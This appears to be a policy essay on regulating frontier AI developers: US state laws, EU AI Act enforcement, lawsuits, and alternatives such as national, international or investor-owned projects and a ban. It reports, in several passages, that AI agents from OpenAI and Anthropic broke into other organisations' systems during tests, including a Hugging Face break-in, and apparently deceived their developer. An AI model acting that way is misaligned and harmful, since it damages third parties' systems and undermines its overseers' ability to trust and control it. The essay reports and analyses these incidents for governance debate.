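The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage, so only the last heading could have required OpenAI to report it. That heading excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's tests had a different purpose, but the company could still dispute whether its agents had deceived it and how much that raised the risk. New York has a shorter deadline but uses nearly the same list, so OpenAI could make the same arguments there.

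The public may not learn about an incident even if a company reports it. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will instead publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the Hugging Face incident may show whether his office is willing to use its powers against a leading developer.

Lawmakers in both states have tried to go further. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Neither state requires an outside audit. A company must describe its approach to using third parties, but it could presumably meet that requirement by saying it rarely uses them.

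### Europe's power to recall a model

Under *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whose safety and security chapter applies only to these providers. A company that doesn't follow the code, like Meta, must show this in another adequate way. Christoph expects such companies to get more requests for information.

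The Commission can increase the pressure on a company in stages, starting with a demand for documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and ask for the source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then request that the company reduce a risk or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", and it can fine a company that refuses. If a company offers safety measures, the Commission can make them legally binding. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice".

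A company would lose many customers in a European recall, but it could still sell the model elsewhere and use it to build the next one. A recall would have little effect if the company had already published the model's weights.

The law's exemption for research may be a bigger problem. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption may cover the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems. But Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, and it would be odd to require companies to assess those risks and then ignore them when they appear. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest powers would start only at release, and a company could develop a superintelligence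 and use it internally without ever releasing it.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office had judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

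The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would test the limits of the exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

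The Commission has so far used only the mildest of its powers, which is reasonable after four months. But a case could take years, judging by its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Christoph adds that the AI Office has too few people for its job, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Those models may by then be much more capable than today's.

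### How much would a maximum fine hurt?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $102 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly $13,000 a second. At that rate, it takes in California's maximum fine for one violation in about 80 seconds, and New York's $3 million in about four minutes. Each violation could bring a separate fine, but even a hundred fines at California's maximum would cost Alphabet little more than two hours' revenue.

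Europe's maximum fine is much more serious, at 3% of a year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth. For Alphabet, Christoph puts this at more than €9 billion. The fine would be a smaller burden on a fast-growing company, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue. If revenue had since tripled, the maximum fine would be 1% of the current year's revenue, or less than four days' worth.

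A company might therefore accept even the largest European fine if it expected a few weeks' lead over its rivals to be worth more than 11 days' revenue. Being forced to withdraw a model is harder to treat as a business expense.

### Washington's voluntary reviews and its export controls

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order of June 2, set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the administration rejected an earlier draft that allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The order rules out using the framework as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting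 requirement".

The administration has shared the details of the framework only with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, as did organisations as different as Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some details might have to stay confidential, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

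The government has nevertheless used a law written for another purpose to stop a release. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market. The models became available again after officials worked with Anthropic on security. Export controls restrict who abroad may get a technology, so a company with customers worldwide presumably can't comply without withdrawing the model.

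By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, this power to stop counts for more than most because someone has used it. But its purpose is to keep technology from foreign rivals, not to contain a model that might escape its developer's control, and nobody has published a test that such a model must pass. The administration used this power in June, but in September it was threatening developers with consequences if they slowed down. Because so much is left to the president's judgement, the power can't give the public much assurance.

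### Federal attempts to override state laws

Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to one from December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation 99 to 1 in July 2025, but the House draft of June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years.

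California and New York use nearly the same definitions in their laws on catastrophic risk, and both let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following an approved federal standard. Companies' complaint that they can't easily follow different rules in every state is therefore weaker for these laws, though it is fair in general.

Giving up state laws would be easier to justify if stronger federal ones replaced them. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a draft in September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. A federal power to stop a release would be worth much more than California's power to fine a company $1 million, but only if officials used it. If they didn't, there would be no state laws to fall back on. In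 a second letter that month, ARI (2026) and its allies asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to add further requirements.

On September 11, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same day, supporters of Senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory safety reviews tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and one Republican senator objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Warner will try again. Under the normal procedure, the bill would probably need 60 of the 100 votes.

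*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing for a vote on their own bill. While Congress was divided, the six companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, also on September 29.

### Amodei's plan for a federal law

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in November, Dario Amodei set out what such a law should contain. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

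The wait would delay progress by less than its own length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose that model lets a company work twice as fast as it could without AI, and the new one would let it work two and a half times as fast. During a 75-day wait, the company does 150 days of unaided work instead of 187.5. It can make up the difference in 15 days with the new model, so it ends up 15 days behind. If the new model would make it four times as fast, it ends up 37.5 days behind. The rule would therefore slow a company most when its progress was speeding up most, which is an advantage.

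A 90-day wait would also give evaluators time to work, though possibly not enough. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models after 16 weeks, which is about three weeks longer.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as he had called the September statements. Anthropic can afford a large compliance department, and its staff would probably advise the people who wrote the tests. A small start-up might have neither advantage. But a law can exempt small companies, as California's does with its revenue threshold, and a company that mainly wanted to protect its position could have proposed a plan without a power to block its own training. Sacks's objection is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the tests, but a weaker reason to have no law.

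The power to block training would also be hard to use in practice, because officials would have to judge a model before it exists, using forecasts from the company that wants to build it. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might resist human control. The government might therefore block nearly all training if companies had to show it was safe, and none if officials had to show it was dangerous. Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the company, but they can rely on established trials.

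People who fear superintelligence more than Amodei does object instead that the plan does too little. It rejects a general pause, and a 90-day wait after each major model wouldn't provide the many years that Eli Lifland thinks the safety work needs.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because it would be unsafe to wait until a superintelligence exists before deciding it is illegal, the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits.

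Much of the criticism is about those traits. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. Supporters might reply that today's AI has already broken into other organisations' systems. Still, a company needs to know in advance which systems are illegal, and a list of traits broad enough to cover every dangerous system will probably cover useful ones too.

Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Self-improvement is closer to the danger that most worries Paul Christiano and Amodei, but it is hard to say where it begins. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and if that counts, the ban would shut down much of the company's current work. If only fully automated research counts, a company could avoid the ban by having one person approve whatever the AI suggested.

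A ban in one country also wouldn't bind developers in another. American companies lead by months, so Chinese developers might catch up during a long pause. A ban would still remove the most advanced developers from the race and might make an international agreement easier to reach, but its supporters can't promise either. Neither Amodei's plan nor the ban had become law by early December.

### How liability changes a company's incentives

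Courts can act without waiting for Congress, because American law already lets people sue a company whose carelessness harms them. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company should therefore take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the precaution's cost, P is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

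Suppose better monitoring costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents an expected $100 million of harm, so a company that had to pay for the whole accident would buy it. But if the company thinks victims would win in court only 40% of the time, the monitoring saves the company an expected $40 million, which is less than it costs, so the company has a financial reason not to buy it.

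Liability works worst for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of harm, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed extra damages when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for some of the risk it created before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or destroy the courts. But judges might reasonably hesitate to punish a company for a catastrophe that didn't happen, especially when experts disagree about how likely it was.

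### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents caused roughly that kind of accident in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes a tracker of the agents' misbehaviour that includes a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face itself had not publicly sought to hold OpenAI responsible by early September, when Huxiu reported that the two companies were working together to repair the damage.

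Negligence is the most natural legal theory in a case like this. The person suing would have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused them harm. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed helps to show the lack of reasonable precautions.

Plaintiffs would probably have the most trouble showing harm. Someone who lost nothing when the agents entered a server holding their data may not be able to sue. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage.

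The federal law against hacking lets victims sue too, but it generally requires that someone broke in intentionally. As Huxiu notes, a person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes. But OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the law has no established way to treat a program's aims as its maker's intent.

Even a failed lawsuit can force a company to reveal a lot. Once a case gets past the early stages, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but it brought out emails and sworn testimony that no AI safety law had uncovered. Companies know this and often settle first, in which case the public may learn nothing.

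### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

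These laws suit the purpose in some ways. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a judge can order a company to stop such a practice before a disaster happens. "Unfair" is a broad word that might cover AI development, since it is hard to think of another industry whose executives have publicly said their product might kill everyone.

But since 2004, anyone suing privately under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a risk of extinction doesn't meet that requirement, however large it is. The nonprofits may still qualify, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it had to divert staff time to respond to a practice that threatened its mission, though time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. Public Citizen was already campaigning on AI, so the companies may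 argue that it was only doing its normal work.

The companies could also argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than stop development. California's courts distinguish between failing to ban something and clearly permitting it, which weakens this argument. But a judge might still think that elected politicians should make a decision with such large economic and military consequences. A court ordering a stop would also have to define which models counted as the most advanced, and someone would have to check that the companies obeyed. The order would bind only the five companies in the case, so Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese developers could continue.

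## Would a different kind of developer deserve more trust?

Laws, evaluators and boards can restrain the companies racing to build superintelligence, but they leave those companies in charge. Governments could instead build it themselves, spread its ownership much more widely, or agree that nobody should build it yet. The table shows who would be in control under each main proposal.

| Proposal | Who would own it | Who would decide | Who could stop it | Where researchers would come from |
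|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project, like the Manhattan Project | One government | The head of government and a few officials | The same people, or a legislature that knew enough to cut off the money | Mostly existing companies, working as contractors |
| International laboratory, like CERN | Member states | A council with one vote per state | A majority of the council, or the host country | Member states, attracted by its computers |
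| Consortium, like Intelsat | Member states, in proportion to what they invest | Members, with more votes for bigger investors | The biggest investors | Companies that win its contracts |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Directors whom the shareholders elect | The directors or the host government | The job market, with pay partly in shares |
| Merger of the leading developers | Their present shareholders, or a group of states | One board | That board or the host government | The merged companies, which employ most of them already |
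| Inspectorate over private developers, like the IAEA | The present owners | The companies, within agreed limits | Whoever the treaty names | The companies as now, though the inspectorate needs experts too |
| Not building until stated conditions are met | Nobody | Governments, which judge whether the world has met the conditions | Governments | Nobody builds it, but safety and verification work needs staff |

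### A national project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the US government in about three years. A similar project for AI could end the race between American companies, and no shareholder would lose money if it stopped over a safety problem. But China would hardly ignore it, so a race between countries might replace the one between companies.

The original Manhattan Project also had very little oversight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman didn't know until President Roosevelt died. In July 1945, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender on published terms, but it never reached him. Warnings get lost at AI companies too, but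 an employee there can go to a rival or a newspaper, which could lead to imprisonment for someone on a secret government project.

A government project might struggle to recruit leading researchers, because federal salaries are far below what Meta offers and many of these researchers are foreigners who might not get security clearance. The government could avoid the pay problem by contracting with AI companies, as it did with DuPont and the University of California for the Manhattan Project in the 1940s. But mostly the same people would then build superintelligence, with greater secrecy.

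### An international laboratory or a consortium

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, attracts scientists from many countries because it has equipment that none of those countries would pay for alone. An international AI laboratory could attract researchers in the same way by offering them enormous computing power. If enough countries joined, it would also have a better claim than any company to act for humanity.

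But CERN is a poor model for a project that must keep secrets. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results, and publishing the design of a superintelligence would be reckless. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep spies out. Such a laboratory might also be slow. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008.

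Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, was more businesslike. Member countries' votes depended mostly on how much they invested in the system and used it, so the United States dominated at first. Intelsat also moved quickly: its founders signed their first agreement in August 1964 and had a satellite in orbit the following April, although American engineers had started work on it earlier. An AI consortium could likewise start with existing companies' technology and let other countries buy in.

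Neither model would end the race by itself. Countries outside a joint AI project could start rival projects, just as the Soviet Union set up its own satellite network, Intersputnik. The project's members would also have to ban competing projects at home. Agreeing on that ban would be the hardest part of the problem, whichever kind of organisation the governments chose.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

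Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, thinks an improved version of the present system may be the best realistic option. In that version, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. He doesn't take a position on whether one company would be better than several.

The shares could carry different numbers of votes. In his illustration, anyone could buy Class A shares, with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could hold Class B shares, with ten votes each, or Class C shares, with 1,000 each. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. These classes could greatly concentrate control. In a company with 1,000 Class A shares, 50 Class B shares and one Class C share, the Class C shareholder would cast 40% of the votes and receive about 0.1% of the profits.

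Foreign investors would need to believe that the host government wouldn't seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom therefore wants governments to promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could also keep data centres and model weights in several countries.

His most striking suggestion is a kill switch that foreign governments control. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres keep running only while at least four of the countries send regular signed messages. If the United States broke its promises, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but no single country could. The same switch could stop a dangerous training run. But it is hard to imagine the American military relying on computers that foreign governments could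 turn off.

Bostrom also wants stronger corporate governance. The board would meet more often than an ordinary one and have its own resources for oversight, and nonprofits with a duty to humanity would ideally own a large stake. The host government would set safety rules, could halt development, and might place officials inside the company. His model would still require trusting particular people. Because AI may change faster than anyone can write regulations, he expects a lot to depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions.

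Bostrom's case for his plan is largely that it would take less time to set up. The companies, their investors and the laws that protect shareholders already exist, whereas he thinks a strong international agency could take years or decades to build. Executives would also have less reason to fight his plan than to fight nationalisation, and governments could add inspectors and treaties later.

He also argues that American property law is more reliable than an international agreement. During the Second World War, the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law, but it can't so easily take private property without paying, because the Constitution requires compensation, even for foreign owners.

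Bostrom thinks his model would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American national project. He compares them on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. Global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96, because it would leave out almost 96% of humanity. The difference is small, and both scores are close to the worst possible.

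The protections that reassure investors could also make the company harder to stop. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders would defend it if a government tried to seize it, but they would have the same reason to resist a two-year halt. Their lawyers might call the halt expropriation. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for closing their nuclear plants early, partly to settle a case that one of them had taken to international arbitration. A long pause in AI could cost investors hundreds of times as much.

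A company can also have many owners and still be controlled by a few. Anthropic moved towards Bostrom's model when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its trust and founders can together choose every director.

A LessWrong commenter on Bostrom's paper, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected on moral grounds that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. A reply suggested taxing the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above $1 trillion. That would still leave most of the windfall in place.

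### The three endgames Altman described to his staff

In October 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about three ways the race might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu notes that the report relied on two people who knew what he had said, so some details may be wrong.

Altman favoured an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would enforce safety standards on private developers. Under the second option, which he called the "Demis plan" after an old idea of Demis Hassabis's, the leading developers would merge, or pool their work in something like CERN, and supply new models to the countries taking part.

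Under the third option, the "Eliezer plan", one company would build AI that improves itself, then use its economic power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips AI runs on. Altman said, "Obviously I think that one's terrible" (quoted in The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames*, 2026).

Altman said he wanted people to stay in control of AI and didn't want a few people or a single company to hold all the industry's power. Those are good reasons, but he had little to lose by giving them, since OpenAI isn't far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Long reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* that Altman mentioned the third option only for completeness, and that some staff heard it as a dig at Anthropic. The option's name is unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

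A merger would relieve the pressure on each developer to cut corners, at least until another developer caught up. It would probably need an exemption from antitrust law. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* identifies antitrust law as a problem even for agreements to slow down. A merger would also have many of the same dangers as a single dominant company. Researchers who thought the merged company reckless would have no comparable employer to join, outsiders could no longer compare its safety work with a close rival's, and insiders who wanted to seize power would face less competition.

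Inspection is more promising, but the real IAEA can't stop a country from building a weapon. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors check a country's nuclear material against what the country has declared. If something is wrong, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An exact copy for AI would therefore be weakest against the two countries that matter most in AI development.

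Even so, inspectors could tell each country whether the other was slowing down, which would make it less risky to slow down first. Altman and his co-founders suggested in 2023 that such a body could track computing power and energy use, and big data centres are hard to hide. The body would also have to compete with the companies for staff.

Altman said OpenAI would need to decide within a year which option to push for. He also told staff that the company must not lose ground to competitors in the meantime. Other developers can say the same, and if they all do, an agreement may come too late to matter.

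### Not building superintelligence yet

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it matters much less who builds it. Even a well-run international laboratory could lose control of it, as a reckless company would. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement therefore called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, both signed. The American bill to ban superintelligence would put a similar idea into law, but only in one country.

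About 60 million people die each year, and waiting to build a superintelligence could mean failing to prevent many deaths that it might have learned to prevent. But a catastrophe could kill all eight billion people alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk over three years is even roughly right, a delay that allowed useful safety work could easily be worth it.

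Whether governments could enforce a delay is much less certain. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. It could do this partly because the treaty provided for no inspectors. A ban on superintelligence would need an inspectorate more powerful than the IAEA. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but as algorithms improve, smaller data centres will be enough to develop superintelligence.

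The conditions for lifting the ban are also open to dispute. A few stubborn scientists could deny that a consensus existed, or an impatient government could announce one. Someone would have to define in advance what evidence would meet the conditions.

Researchers who knew how to build the prohibited systems would lose their jobs under a ban. Weapons scientists posed a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States, Japan and the European Community joined Russia in setting up a centre in Moscow that paid them to do civilian research. Governments could offer AI researchers well-paid work on alignment and verification, which the world would need anyway.

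### Are governments more trustworthy than companies?

Most of these alternatives would give governments more power over AI. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while the public has no comparable power over Mark Zuckerberg. But a government also has an army and can keep its actions secret. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is the best recent evidence of how the US government behaves when a developer refuses a request.

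The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

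Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the armed forces fight. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supports the administration in the case, says a company can decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need to know that a model won't refuse an order during a battle.

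Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its limits were also only contractual, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating afterwards with the company it had treated as a possible saboteur,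 telling it "we are very close here".

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear isn't absurd. Lin had found that Anthropic can't access a model once the military is using it, but the company could still design the next version differently.

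The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably grant the request.

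The Pentagon was entitled to insist on its terms, but it could have done so by buying another company's model. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from customers who had nothing to do with the military looks much more like punishment.

The dispute also exposes a gap in Bostrom's protections, because a government can put enormous pressure on a developer without expropriating it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but nobody took its property, so the constitutional right to compensation would have been little help.

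If the government had built Claude, no outside company could have refused to let it use the model for surveillance. But Anthropic also needed a court, which is part of the government, to protect it from the president. This is a good reason to divide power over AI among companies, officials and judges.

It also suggests that trusting a government with the power to stop superintelligence is safer than trusting it with the power to build and use it. An official who wrongly blocks a model does harm, but far less than one who turns a superintelligence on the government's critics. Even after this dispute, Anthropic evidently wants the government to have some power to stop superintelligence. Long reports that the company gave members of Congress a draft bill, with much the same thresholds as California's SB 53, that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of AI that might cause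 a catastrophe.

### How the alternatives compare

The safest arrangements below tend to be the hardest to set up. The ratings are judgements about the next few years, assuming each arrangement works roughly as its supporters intend. A good rating for concentration of power means the arrangement spreads power widely.

| Alternative | Safety incentives | Legitimacy | Concentration of power | Feasibility |
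|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Fair: no shareholders, but a race with other countries | Fair: voters choose its leaders, but foreigners have no say | Poor: one government would control both an army and a superintelligence | Fair: it has a precedent, but companies would resist |
| International laboratory | Good: no profit motive, and less racing if the main powers join | Good: every member has a vote | Good: no country controls it alone | Poor: slow to set up and hard to keep secure |
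| Consortium | Fair: members share the risks but expect a return | Fair: rich countries have more votes | Fair: several countries share control, but one may dominate | Fair: a few allies could start it quickly |
| Open global investment | Poor: shareholders still profit from speed | Fair: anyone can invest, but votes follow money | Fair: the company and its host government can check each other | Good: it is close to the present system |
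| Merger | Fair: the members stop racing, but outsiders don't | Poor: a private board would decide for everyone, unless states owned it | Poor: it removes the closest rivals | Poor: it faces antitrust law and leaders who distrust each other |
| Inspectorate | Good: rivals can slow down together and check that others are doing so | Good: governments agree on the same limits for everyone | Fair: several developers survive, but their owners keep control | Poor: it needs both the United States and China |
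| Not building yet | Good: nobody gains by rushing if enforcement works | Good: the public has a say before anyone takes the risk | Good: nobody has a superintelligence, though the enforcers gain power | Poor: it needs a global agreement and very strong inspection |
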